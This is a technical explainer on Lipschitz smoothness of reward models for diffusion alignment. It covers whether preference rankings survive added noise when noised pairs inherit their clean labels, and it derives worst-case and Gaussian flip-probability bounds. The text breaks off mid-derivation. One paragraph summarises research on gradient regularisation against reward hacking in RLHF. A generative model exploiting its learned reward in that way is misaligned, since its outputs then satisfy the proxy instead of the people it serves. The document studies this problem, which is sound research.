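# Lipschitz smoothness of reward models and the stability of preference rankings under noise

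## Reward models, preference pairs and noisy samples

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a single number to a sample, such as an image together with its text prompt. Developers train it on human judgements so that the samples people prefer get higher numbers, then use it in place of those people when they adjust a generative model. Diffusion models and their close relatives produce a picture or video by removing noise step by step, so the reward model often has to score samples that are still quite noisy. Annotators do not usually judge such samples. Instead, developers commonly take two clean samples that someone has already compared, add random noise to both, and assume that the preferred one is still better. Whether this assumption is safe depends partly on the reward model's Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast the reward can change as its input changes.

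### From comparisons to scores

Each preference pair in the training data contains two samples for the same prompt, x_w and x_l, of which the annotator preferred x_w. The reward model r scores each sample given the prompt, which the formulas here omit. The margin is the difference r(x_w) − r(x_l). A positive margin means the model ranks the pair as the annotator did.

To turn scores into a training objective, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the margin alone:

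P(x_w preferred to x_l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x_w) − r(x_l)]))

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs. Suppose the model gives the preferred image a score of 1.7 and the other 0.5. The margin is 1.2, the probability is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. If the two scores are swapped, the margin is −1.2, the probability is 0.23 and the loss is 1.46, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly has a much larger effect on training. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the margins or the loss. Doubling every score preserves the ranking but raises the probability in the first case from 0.77 to 0.92, so a margin is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

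For many purposes, a reward model only needs to put outputs in the right order. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind for a generator with a finite set of possible outputs, tuned to maximise a reward with a penalty for straying from its starting point. If the reward puts every pair of outputs in the same order as the true reward, the tuned generator scores higher on the true reward than the original, however wrong the individual scores are.

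Reward models are therefore usually judged by pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs on which the margin is positive. Guessing gives about 50%. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test set of some 26,500 video pairs from 12 generators, and their reward model reached 73.6% on it when they excluded pairs that annotators had called ties. Pairwise accuracy counts only the sign of the margin, so a pair ranked correctly by a small margin counts as much as one ranked correctly by a large margin, even though a disturbance to the scores is more likely to reverse the first.

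The same work shows that the choice of loss also affects the margins. Annotators had recorded ties as well as wins, and a model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss often gave large margins to tied pairs. An extended loss with a third outcome for ties reduced those margins towards zero and kept large margins for clear wins. A large margin from the plain loss is therefore weaker evidence of a clear human preference than it appears.

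### How noise enters a sample

Diffusion and flow-matching models learn to generate by learning to undo a noising process. Write x_0 for a clean sample and ε for a draw of Gaussian noise of the same shape. The noisy sample at level t is

x_t = α(t)x_0 + σ(t)ε

where α(t) falls and σ(t) rises as t goes from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). Diffusion models typically choose the two so that their squares add up to one. Rectified flow, the variant behind many recent image and video generators, uses α(t) = 1 − t and σ(t) = t. At t = 0.8 a rectified-flow sample is thus one fifth picture and four fifths noise. A diffusion schedule that has also cut the picture to one fifth would add noise with a weight of about 0.98.

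During training, the network takes x_t and t as input and learns to predict the noise or, in rectified flow, the velocity ε − x_0, which points from the sample to the noise. To generate a sample, one starts from pure noise and follows the predictions backwards in small steps.

In most current systems, x_0 is a latent rather than an array of pixels. A latent is a smaller array that a separate network, the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), produces by compressing the image or video. A matching decoder turns latents back into pixels. Noise is added to the latent, and the generator also works on latents. Distances between samples, which matter for smoothness, are therefore distances between latents and may not reflect how different two pictures look.

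When somebody adds noise to a preference pair, there are two ways to do it. With shared noise, both samples receive the same draw ε, and the noise cancels from their difference:

x_t^w − x_t^l = α(t)(x_w − x_l)

When each sample gets its own noise draw, the difference between the noisy samples includes a random term σ(t)(ε_w − ε_l). Using the same draw for both samples cancels this term, so the direction from one sample to the other stays the same and only the distance shrinks, to a fifth of its original value at t = 0.8 in rectified flow. The difference in scores may still not be preserved, because r is nonlinear and the noise has moved both of its inputs.

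The literature on preferences also uses "noise" for two things other than the noise in x_t. The first is a wrong preference label, as when a tired annotator clicks on the wrong answer. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) models this by swapping winner and loser with probability ε, which is a rate here and unrelated to the Gaussian draw above. The second is random error in the score. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes the standard version, introduced by the psychologist Thurstone in 1927, in which the observer perceives an object's true utility plus a Gaussian error. If two objects have utilities 1.0 and 0.8 and each error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the better object comes out ahead about 61% of the time. Neither kind of noise changes the samples themselves. From here on,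 "noise" means Gaussian noise added to the sample, unless the text says otherwise.

### Why anyone scores half-denoised samples

Many alignment methods score only the finished image. This is simpler than scoring intermediate samples, but a single final score does not show which denoising steps made the image good or bad. Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, call this a temporal credit-assignment problem. Two kinds of method address it by scoring samples during denoising.

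Step-level preference training compares noisy samples from individual denoising steps. Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe one such method, step-by-step preference optimization (SPO), in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*. At each step, the generator takes a noisy image and draws several candidates for the next, slightly less noisy one. A "step-aware" preference model scores the candidates, the best and the worst become a preference pair, and the generator learns to favour the better one. A randomly chosen candidate then starts the next step. Because both candidates in a pair come from the same noisy image, they differ only in small details, and the preference model has to tell them apart.

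The other is reward guidance, which leaves the generator's weights alone and steers it while it samples. Liu and colleagues (2025) change the predicted velocity v of a rectified-flow model to

v − w · t/(1 − t) · ∇r(x_t)

where ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to the noisy latent and w sets the strength. Sampling runs against the velocity, so subtracting the gradient here moves the latent towards higher reward. The factor t/(1 − t) equals 0.25 at t = 0.2 and 4 at t = 0.8 (they skip t = 1, where it would be infinite). This kind of guidance therefore multiplies the gradient most at the noise levels where a preference label for clean samples is furthest from what it described. Feng and colleagues handle the size differently: they normalise the gradient and scale it to the length of the sampler's own step, so that only its direction matters.

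An ordinary reward model, trained on finished images, does badly on noisy samples. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) gives three reasons. Scoring each step requires estimating the clean latent from the noisy one and decoding it into pixels, which is slow. At high noise, the estimate is blurry and unlike the reward model's training data. The model also usually doesn't take the noise level as an input. *Consistent Noisy Latent Rewards for Trajectory Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* also criticizes pixel-level reward models, whose sensitivity to noise makes their estimates on noisy latents unreliable. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a latent reward model trained only on clean samples gave poor guidance too.

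The remedy is a noise-conditioned reward model r(x_t, t), which takes the noisy sample and its noise level as input. Several groups build it from the generator's network, which is already trained to process noisy latents. The reward model still needs preference labels for noisy pairs.

### The inherited label

Those labels come from the clean pairs. Liu and colleagues (2025) add identical noise to the two videos of a pair, "assuming their relative preference remains unchanged", and then apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the noised pair as if the annotator had judged it. A label reused in this way is an inherited label. They note in their appendix that SPO relies on the same assumption, and the SPO paper confirms this. In it, Liang and colleagues pick a random noise level for each labelled pair, add the same noise to both images and train their step-aware model to predict the human choice, "assuming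 that their preference order can be kept". One difference is that their scorer, which builds on the image-text model CLIP, receives an estimate of the clean image computed from the noisy one, rather than the noisy image itself.

Diffusion-DPO and D3PO, two earlier methods, train the generator by giving every intermediate state the label of the finished image. Liang and colleagues designed SPO to avoid this, taking the generator's labels from the step-aware model instead. But that model learned from noised copies of clean pairs, which kept the clean pairs' labels, so SPO still uses inherited labels to train the scorer.

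A later paper, *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, states the assumption most explicitly: if one clean latent is preferred to another, the order stays the same after noise of equal intensity is added to both. Equal intensity does not require identical noise, and the paper's formula for the noisy latents gives each image its own independent noise term. The paper also describes pairs that are likely to violate the assumption, and filters its training data accordingly.

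Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, return to shared noise and keep the clean label at every noise level, but make the model's prediction less certain as the noise grows. They replace Bradley-Terry with Thurstone's model and let the variance of the score error (a separate quantity from the noise in the sample) rise with the sample noise, as 2σ(t)² + 0.01. With a margin of 0.5, the probability that the labelled winner is better is 0.9998 on a clean pair and 0.62 at t = 0.8 in rectified flow. The adjustment makes a wrong inherited label less harmful at high noise but cannot correct it, since the labelled winner stays the same even when t is close to 1 and hardly anything of either picture is left.

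Feng and colleagues still used shared noise and the same variance adjustment in August 2026. Their labels are a step further from human judgement, because a reward model for clean images ranks each pair, and the noisy latents inherit that ranking. If that model ranks a clean pair wrongly, the noisy versions are mislabelled at every noise level. Feng and colleagues also train on finished images with noise added, whereas in use their model receives latents from partway through the generator's denoising process, which may not look quite the same.

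Smoothness is supposed to justify the assumption. If the score never changes by more than L times the distance its input moves, then noise of a known size can shift each of the two scores by only a limited amount. The order of the pair cannot change as long as the combined shift is smaller than the clean margin.

The work on noisy preference pairs described above assumes that order is preserved and does not derive this from smoothness. Related work contains parts of that argument. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025), which studies preference data synthesised in a latent space, assumes that the decoder is Lipschitz and that the best possible reward function is Hölder continuous, meaning that the score changes by at most a constant times some power α of the distance moved. The Lipschitz condition is the case α = 1. The paper justifies the assumption by arguing that a network of finite size with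 bounded weights and standard activation functions is continuous in its inputs. This is reasonable, but it does not limit the size of the constant, and a guarantee with an enormous constant is too weak to protect any ranking.

*Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) estimates the Lipschitz constant from denoising trajectories of the image generator SD-Turbo, dividing differences in reward by distances in latent space. The largest ratio is between about 0.0018 and 0.0025, depending on the reward function. The paper uses these values, which look small, to justify predicting rewards along a trajectory. But the ratios compare states within a trajectory, not two rival images under added noise, and the largest ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on the true constant. A small constant also doesn't by itself show that rankings are stable, because dividing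 every score by ten would shrink the constant and every margin by the same factor.

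## What a Lipschitz constant says about a reward model

A reward r is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every two samples x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. If L = 4, moving a sample by a distance of 0.1 can raise or lower its score by at most 0.4.

L also equals the largest gradient norm of the reward, as Scaman and Virmaux recall in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018). Along a straight line from x to y, each small step changes the score by at most the gradient norm at that point times the length of the step, so the total change is at most the largest gradient norm times the distance from x to y. A short step along the steepest gradient can change the score at a rate arbitrarily close to this bound, so L can't be smaller. The argument still holds for rewards with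 kinks, because a Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere.

### Two small examples

The linear reward r(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has the gradient (3, 4) everywhere. Its norm is 5, so L = 5. L describes only the direction in which the score changes fastest. A step of length 1 in that direction, (0.6, 0.8), adds 5 to the score, while a step of the same length in the direction (0.8, −0.6) adds nothing.

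Now take a two-layer network with two hidden ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative:

r(x) = 3·max(0, x₁) + 4·max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Each unit is either on or off, and the reward is linear within each of the four regions that result.

| Units on | Region | Gradient | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | x₁ < 0, x₂ < x₁ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| first | x₁ > 0, x₂ < x₁ | (3, 0) | 3 |
| second | x₁ < 0, x₂ > x₁ | (−4, 4) | 5.66 |
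| both | x₁ > 0, x₂ > x₁ | (−1, 4) | 4.12 |

The largest norm gives L = 5.66. The reward is less steep with both units on than with only the second on, because their effects on x₁ partly cancel.

This L is global and covers every pair of inputs, while a local constant covers only the pairs within some region. For instance, in a small ball around the point (2, 1), only the first unit is on and the local constant is 3. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) uses an intermediate version, an "effective" constant for the area where the data lie and its surroundings.

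Some reward models have only local Lipschitz constants. Attention layers in a standard transformer multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so the slope can keep growing as the input grows. Khromov and Singh note that vision transformers have no theoretical upper bound for this reason. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) argues that reward models made of standard parts do have a finite constant on a bounded set of inputs, and that normalised images and finite datasets stay within such a set. Gaussian noise is unbounded, but very large draws are rare, so a local constant covers noisy samples only with high probability.

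### Lipschitz gradients and flat minima

A reward has a Lipschitz gradient if

‖∇r(x) − ∇r(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖

for all x and y. L limits the slope, and the gradient-Lipschitz constant β limits how fast the slope changes. Optimisation texts call such a function β-smooth, which invites confusion. The reward r(x) = 100x has β = 0 and L = 100. The reward |x| has L = 1 but no finite β, since its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and the ReLU network above has no finite β either. With x² it is the other way round: β = 2, and the slope has no limit.

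In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) study language models tuned against a learned reward. They assume that the learned reward is β-smooth and that the true reward has a Lipschitz constant L. If two answers lie within a distance δ, their true rewards differ by at most Lδ, so a learned reward that separates them by more than some K > Lδ must overstate the gap. Its expected Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds the true reward's by at least 2(P(K) − P(Lδ))² times the share of such pairs, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability for a given margin. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and one such pair in ten, the excess is at least 0.013. A gently sloping reward can also be wrong, but they say that their result doesn't cover this.

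Their training method penalises another gradient, that of the expected reward with respect to the language model's weights, to find a flat optimum where small changes to the weights hardly affect that reward. This flatness concerns changes to the language model's weights, whereas a reward model's Lipschitz constant bounds how much its output can change when its input changes and its own weights stay fixed.

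A reward model can lie in a flatter part of the loss surface and still have a steeper reward. The single-weight reward r(x) = wx shows this for a pair with x_w − x_l = 2. At w = 1, the margin is 2 and the curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to w is about 0.42. At w = 10, the margin is 20 and the curvature is below 0.00000001, but the reward is ten times as steep.

Conversely, sharpness can change while the reward stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights of one layer by α and dividing those of the next by α leaves every output, and therefore L, unchanged. But the curvature of the loss with respect to the second layer's weights grows by a factor of α², or 10,000 for α = 100. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, use this rescaling to show that any minimum with non-zero curvature has equivalent minima that are arbitrarily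 sharp.

In trained networks the two properties may still go together. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the fact that the first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix to bound the input gradients at training points. The bound tightens as the minimum gets flatter. The paper also reports a strong correlation between weight gradients and input gradients in two image classifiers. According to *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023), the bound doesn't explain this correlation, because it contains a factor that depends on the size of the weights and inputs and varies so much that the correlation with sharpness can be positive or negative.

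More recent work has tried to derive robustness guarantees directly from flatness. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness to input changes. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in their certificate that affects even small changes. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient is zero on average over the training set, but it needn't be zero for any single example. In his counterexample, three training examples share the same input but not the same label. Moving that input by 1% raises the loss on one of them by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the certificate allows. Opazo's corrected bound applies to changes in the network's last hidden layer (its features). Extending it to inputs requires a separate Lipschitz bound on the map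 from inputs to features, so flatness does not remove the need to know L.

### The margin-to-Lipschitz ratio

Since rescaling the scores changes L and the margins by the same factor, a small L means little on its own. Dividing the margin by L removes the scale:

margin-to-Lipschitz ratio = [r(x_w) − r(x_l)] / L

With a margin of 1.2 and L = 4, the ratio of margin to L is 0.3. Multiplying every score by 0.01 changes the margin to 0.012 and L to 0.04, so the ratio is still 0.3.

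*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about classifiers. Dividing a network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network with a constant of 1 that makes the same decisions and is equally robust. A temperature, a fixed number that multiplies the outputs inside the loss, can then restore their original scale. Likewise, in the Bradley-Terry loss, a reward with L = 4 gives the same probabilities as a quarter of that reward with a temperature of 4.

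Training tends to increase the scale of the scores. Once a model ranks all its training pairs correctly, it can lower the Bradley-Terry loss further just by enlarging every score. Khromov and Singh trained small classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, which can be lowered in the same way, and their lower-bound estimate of L grew 63-fold in a network 256 units wide and 40-fold in one 65,536 units wide. L also grew when they used squared error, so this effect can't be the whole explanation. Comparing the raw L of two reward models, or of two checkpoints of one model, may show little more than a difference in the units of their scores.

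The ratio is a distance, and it has a ceiling. The definition of L holds for any two samples, including the two in the preference pair:

r(x_w) − r(x_l) ≤ L‖x_w − x_l‖

Dividing both sides by L shows that the ratio cannot exceed the distance ‖x_w − x_l‖, however the model was trained. The ratio equals this distance only if the score rises at the maximum rate along the entire straight line from x_l to x_w. In the linear example, a pair that differs by (0.6, 0.8) has a margin of 5 and a ratio of 1, equal to its distance. A pair that differs by (1, 0) is equally far apart but has a margin of 3 and a ratio of 0.6. If the nearly identical candidates that SPO compares also lie close together, their ratios must be small.

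If the preferred response x_w stays fixed, the rejected response x_l must move at least the reward margin divided by L before the ranking can flip. Classifiers have a similar guarantee, a certified radius within which no change to the input alters the decision. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) derives a radius that is inversely proportional to the classifier's Lipschitz constant.

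A constant reward has L = 0, the smoothest value possible, but it ranks nothing. Its margins are also all zero, so the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Khromov and Singh similarly warn that, for networks in general, a Lipschitz constant close to zero over the whole input space implies an essentially useless function.

A step-shaped reward gives 1 to every x above zero and 0 to the rest. Its score jumps by 1 over an arbitrarily short distance, so it has no finite L, and the ratio of score gap to L is effectively zero for every pair. A pair at 10 and −10 still keeps its order as long as neither sample crosses zero. Replacing the jump with a ramp of width 0.1 gives L = 10 and a ratio of 0.1 for this pair. A ramp from −10 to 10 gives L = 0.05 and a ratio of 20, which is the distance between the two samples. All three rewards rank the pair correctly, so a small ratio is poor evidence that a ranking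 is fragile, though a large one is good evidence that it is stable.

Suppose a reward model's slope is at most 1 wherever real images lie but reaches 1,000 in some remote region. For a pair with a margin of 1, the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant is 0.001 with the global constant and at least 1 with the local one. The local ratio is the relevant one as long as its region includes everywhere the noise might move the samples.

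Khromov and Singh searched for points away from the training data where classifiers are steeper, and found only modest increases. They trained a small classifier on three classes of points in a square. The largest gradient norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over a million points across the whole square. The increase was small because the steepest places were near the class boundaries, where there were also training points. For an ImageNet classifier, they blended the images with the largest gradient norms, and the norms at the blends were less than twice as large. But a blend of two photographs is much more like a photograph than a latent that is four fifths noise is, so the result may not carry over to noisy samples.

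### Choosing a distance

L is defined only relative to a measure of distance between inputs. For inherited labels, the natural choice is distance in the space where the noise is added, which is usually the latent space. If a reward model scores decoded pixels, its constant with respect to latents is at most its pixel constant times the decoder's constant, so a pixel constant of 0.5 and a decoder constant of 20 allow a latent constant of up to 10. Halving all the latents would double L and halve both the ratios and the distances between samples. Because the ratio depends on the units of the input, though not on those of the score, it has to be compared with noise in the same space.

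The Lipschitz constant also depends on the choice of norm. A 512 by 512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. Adding 0.01 to each of them moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 8.9, but by only 0.01 if distance means the largest change in any single number. If this changes the score by 0.1, the slope is 0.011 by the first measure and 10 by the second. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) derives separate layer constants for these two norms and for the sum of absolute changes. The Euclidean norm suits Gaussian noise, whose Euclidean length is highly predictable in high dimensions.

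Measuring distance between embeddings, the vectors a network such as CLIP uses to summarise images, is riskier. A small scoring layer may have a tiny Lipschitz constant with respect to the embedding even though the encoder beneath it turns a slight change in the image into a large change in the embedding. The low constant then describes only the scoring layer, not the whole reward model.

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small Gaussian shift, because tokens are discrete. One can count edits, but inserting "not" is a single edit that may reverse an answer's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. One can also measure distance between embeddings, but most points in an embedding space correspond to no text. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that distance is hard to define for language models and suggest using the model's hidden representations, which might place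 answers with similar meanings close together. A Lipschitz constant for a text reward therefore depends partly on the chosen representation.

### Estimating L

The four-row table above gave the exact constant of a network with two hidden units, but a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. Under a standard complexity assumption, even approximating it is intractable in general, according to the survey in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026). These are worst-case results. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) presents an exact method for two norms, though not the Euclidean one. In practice, people compute lower and upper bounds on L.

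Dividing the difference in score by the distance for many pairs of samples, and keeping the largest ratio, gives a lower bound. In the two-layer example, the points (1, 3) and (2, 1) have scores of 11 and 6 and lie 2.24 apart, so their ratio is also 2.24, well below the true constant of 5.66. The SD-Turbo figures for image rewards came from ratios like these. The largest gradient norm over the samples is also a lower bound, and Khromov and Singh found it the better estimate. It took a lot of compute for their ImageNet classifiers, which have 1,000 outputs, but a reward model has a single output, so one backward pass gives the whole gradient for a sample.

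The usual way to get an upper bound is to multiply the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. In the two-layer example, the matrices have constants of 1.62 and 5, so the bound is 8.09. This is too high because no input gets the maximum stretch from both layers. Such gaps multiply in deeper networks, and *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes the product as the worst of the bounds it compares. For a ResNet50, a common image classifier, Khromov and Singh found that the upper and lower bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart.

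Scaman and Virmaux could check their estimates on small networks with two inputs, where a fine grid search comes close to the true constant. For a ten-layer network, the search gave 17.1, the product of layer norms gave 19,248, and a tighter method of theirs gave an upper bound of 2,463. If that network were a reward model with a margin of 1, the ratio of the margin to L would be about 0.058 using the grid search and 0.00005 using the product. Only an upper bound on L gives a guarantee, but here the distance guaranteed by the product would be about a thousand times too short. A lower bound gives a more realistic figure in this case, but if the sampling missed a steep region, the ratio is too large and the ranking looks more stable than it is.

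## How much noise a ranking can withstand

Suppose a reward model ranks a clean pair correctly, and noise then moves the two samples by δ_w and δ_l. The Lipschitz constant L is enough to determine when their order is guaranteed to stay the same. Results below without a named source are derived from the definition of L and standard theorems.

### The worst case

The score of the preferred sample can fall by at most L times the distance it moves, and the score of the other sample can rise by at most L times the distance that one moves:

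r(x_w + δ_w) ≥ r(x_w) − L‖δ_w‖

r(x_l + δ_l) ≤ r(x_l) + L‖δ_l‖

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a lower bound on the noisy margin:

r(x_w + δ_w) − r(x_l + δ_l) ≥ [r(x_w) − r(x_l)] − L(‖δ_w‖ + ‖δ_l‖)

The order therefore stays the same whenever the clean margin exceeds L(‖δ_w‖ + ‖δ_l‖). If both samples move by the same distance ‖δ‖, this condition becomes margin > 2L‖δ‖. The order stays the same if each sample moves by less than half the margin-to-Lipschitz ratio, which is 0.15 for the earlier ratio of 0.3.

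Since the ratio can't exceed the distance between the two samples, this guarantee never covers movements of half that distance or more. Movements that large could bring both samples to their midpoint, where any reward model would give them the same score.

The linear reward r(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, which has L = 5, shows that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. The earlier pair, which differs by (0.6, 0.8), has a margin of 5. Moving x_w by (−0.3, −0.4) and x_l by (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.5 each, makes the scores equal, and 0.5 is the smallest distance at which the condition margin > 2L‖δ‖ fails.

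### What sharing the noise adds

With shared noise, δ_w and δ_l are the same vector δ, so the noise can't push the two samples towards each other as it did in the linear example. Even so, L alone doesn't provide a better guarantee.

The one-dimensional reward r(x) = −|x| peaks at zero and has L = 1. If x_w is at 0 and x_l is at −0.4, the margin is 0.4. A shared step of 0.25 to the right moves x_w away from the peak, lowering its score to −0.25, and moves x_l toward the peak, raising its score to −0.15, so the order flips. This happens for every shared step to the right longer than 0.2, which is the margin divided by 2L, so the worst case for shared noise is as bad as for separate noise.

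The flip happens because the slope at x_w differs from the slope at x_l. A limit on how fast the slope changes, the gradient-Lipschitz constant β, therefore helps. Write u for the difference x_w − x_l. The noisy margin is the sum of the small score changes along the straight line from x_l + δ to x_w + δ:

r(x_w + δ) − r(x_l + δ) = ∫₀¹ ∇r(x_l + su + δ) · u ds

The clean margin is the same integral without δ. At each point of the line, adding δ changes the gradient by at most β‖δ‖. The two integrals can therefore differ by at most β‖u‖‖δ‖, and the order survives if

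margin > β‖x_w − x_l‖‖δ‖

A linear reward has β = 0, so shared noise of any size changes both scores by the same amount and leaves their ranking intact.

For pairs that are close together, the condition with β allows much larger movements than the one with L. Take a reward with L = 1 and β = 0.01. A pair 10 apart with a margin of 2 tolerates movements up to 1 under the condition with L and up to 20 under the condition with β. If the pair is only 1 apart and has a margin of 0.2, the limit from L drops to 0.1, while the limit from β stays at 20. Dividing the condition with β by the distance shows that the average slope between the two samples has to exceed β‖δ‖, and this slope needn't shrink when the samples move closer together. SPO compares nearly identical candidates, so its pairs stand to gain the most from shared noise, provided that β is small.

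A ReLU network has no finite β, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. It may still behave as if β were moderate when many small jumps in its slope add up to a gradual change.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, prove a theorem of the same form for robot control. They train a network to denoise an expert's actions and derive a reward from it. The network represents an energy, a number that is lower for actions the expert prefers, and training fits the gradient of this energy (diffusion papers call the negative of this gradient the "score", which is unrelated to a reward model's score). If the learned gradient is within η of the true one everywhere, the learned energy gap between two actions in the same state is wrong by at most η times the distance between the actions. For example, with η = 0.1 and two actions 2 apart, the error is at most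 0.2, so the learned energy orders the actions correctly if the true gap is larger than 0.2.

Their proof also integrates the gradient along the line between the two points. The condition for shared noise follows from their theorem if one treats the shifted reward r(x + δ) as a faulty copy of r(x). The gradients of the two differ by at most β‖δ‖, which takes the place of η. Ji and colleagues don't take this step, since their η describes errors made in training. They call the assumption mild because networks with bounded weights and suitable activations are Lipschitz, but this doesn't make η small enough for a correct ranking. Their choice of activation does affect β. They replace ReLU with Mish, which has no kinks, because their training method has to differentiate the gradient.

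### Random noise

Gaussian noise rarely changes a score by as much as its length allows. A draw σε in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, so σ = 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions gives a length of about 10. If the linear reward 3x₁ + 4x₂ is given 10,000 inputs but still depends only on x₁ and x₂, a movement of length 10 could change the score by 50. But only the part of the noise along the gradient affects the score, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.1. The score therefore typically changes by about 0.5, a hundredth of the worst case.

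Gaussian concentration extends this observation to every Lipschitz function. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, state it for a vector g of independent standard Gaussian numbers and a function f with Lipschitz constant L:

P(|f(g) − E f(g)| ≥ s) ≤ 2 exp(−s²/(2L²))

Here E f(g) is the average of f over the noise. A ranking flips only if the margin decreases, and the bound for movements in one direction doesn't need the factor of 2 in front. *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) gives this one-sided version.

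The proof by Bandeira and colleagues shows why the dimension d is missing from the bound. Shift f so that its average is zero, and let M(λ) be the average of exp(λf(g)). The derivative M′(λ) is the covariance between f(g) and exp(λf(g)). An identity for Gaussian vectors turns this covariance into an average of products of two gradients of f, taken at g and at a mixture of g with an independent copy of it, and weighted by λ exp(λf). No gradient is longer than L, so M′(λ) ≤ λL²M(λ) for positive λ. Because M(0) = 1, it follows that M(λ) ≤ exp(λ²L²/2). Markov's inequality then gives

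P(f(g) ≥ s) ≤ exp(λ²L²/2 − λs)

and λ = s/L² makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely exp(−s²/(2L²)). The proof uses the length of the gradient and never the number of inputs.

To apply the theorem to a preference pair, treat the noisy margin as a function of the noise. Its average is the margin of the smoothed reward,

m = r_σ(x_w) − r_σ(x_l)

where r_σ(x) is the average of r(x + σε). This average is the same for shared and independent noise, since averaging a difference only requires the average of each term. Suppose that m is positive. A flip then requires the noisy margin to fall at least m below its average.

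With independent noise, the margin depends on two separate draws, ε_w and ε_l. Its gradient has one part for each draw, and each part has a length of at most Lσ. Because the parts belong to different inputs, their lengths combine as the sides of a right-angled triangle do, to at most √2·Lσ. Putting this in place of L in the theorem gives

P(flip) ≤ exp(−m²/(4L²σ²))

With shared noise, both gradients refer to the same draw, and they may point in opposite directions. The combined length can then reach 2Lσ, and the bound becomes

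P(flip) ≤ exp(−m²/(8L²σ²))

When only L is known, sharing the noise weakens the guarantee. If β is finite, the two gradients can differ by at most β‖x_w − x_l‖, and the bound is exp(−m²/(2β²‖x_w − x_l‖²σ²)). This is better than the bound for independent noise when β‖x_w − x_l‖ is less than √2·L.

We can check the bound against a linear reward with independent noise, because the noisy margin is then exactly Gaussian. With L = 1, m = 1 and σ = 0.3, the true flip probability is 0.9% and the bound is 6.2%. The bound has the right exponent but is about seven times too large here.

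If L holds only within a region, one can extend the reward beyond that region with the same constant, since every Lipschitz function on a subset of a Euclidean space has such an extension. The flip probability is then at most the bound for the extended reward plus the probability that either sample leaves the region.

An average slope can also replace the maximum. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which Bandeira and colleagues prove, bounds the variance of f(g) by the average of the squared gradient length. Suppose the reward from the earlier case, whose slope reaches 1,000 only in some remote region, has a root-mean-square slope of 1 over the noise around each sample. With m = 1 and σ = 0.1, the bound that uses L = 1,000 is practically 1, which makes it useless. By Poincaré's inequality, the variance of the margin under independent noise is at most 0.02. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided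 version of Chebyshev's, then limits the flip probability to 0.02/(0.02 + 1), or about 2%. This bound shrinks much more slowly with m than the exponential one, but it uses an average slope, which one can estimate from samples, unlike a maximum.

### The averages can move

All these probabilities depend on m, the margin of the smoothed reward, while the preference label and the clean ranking concern the margin of r itself. The two margins can differ because averaging over noise can shift the two samples' scores by different amounts.

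L limits the shift, but not by much. Moving a sample by σε changes its score by at most Lσ‖ε‖, and the average length of ε is at most √d, so

|r_σ(x) − r(x)| ≤ Lσ√d

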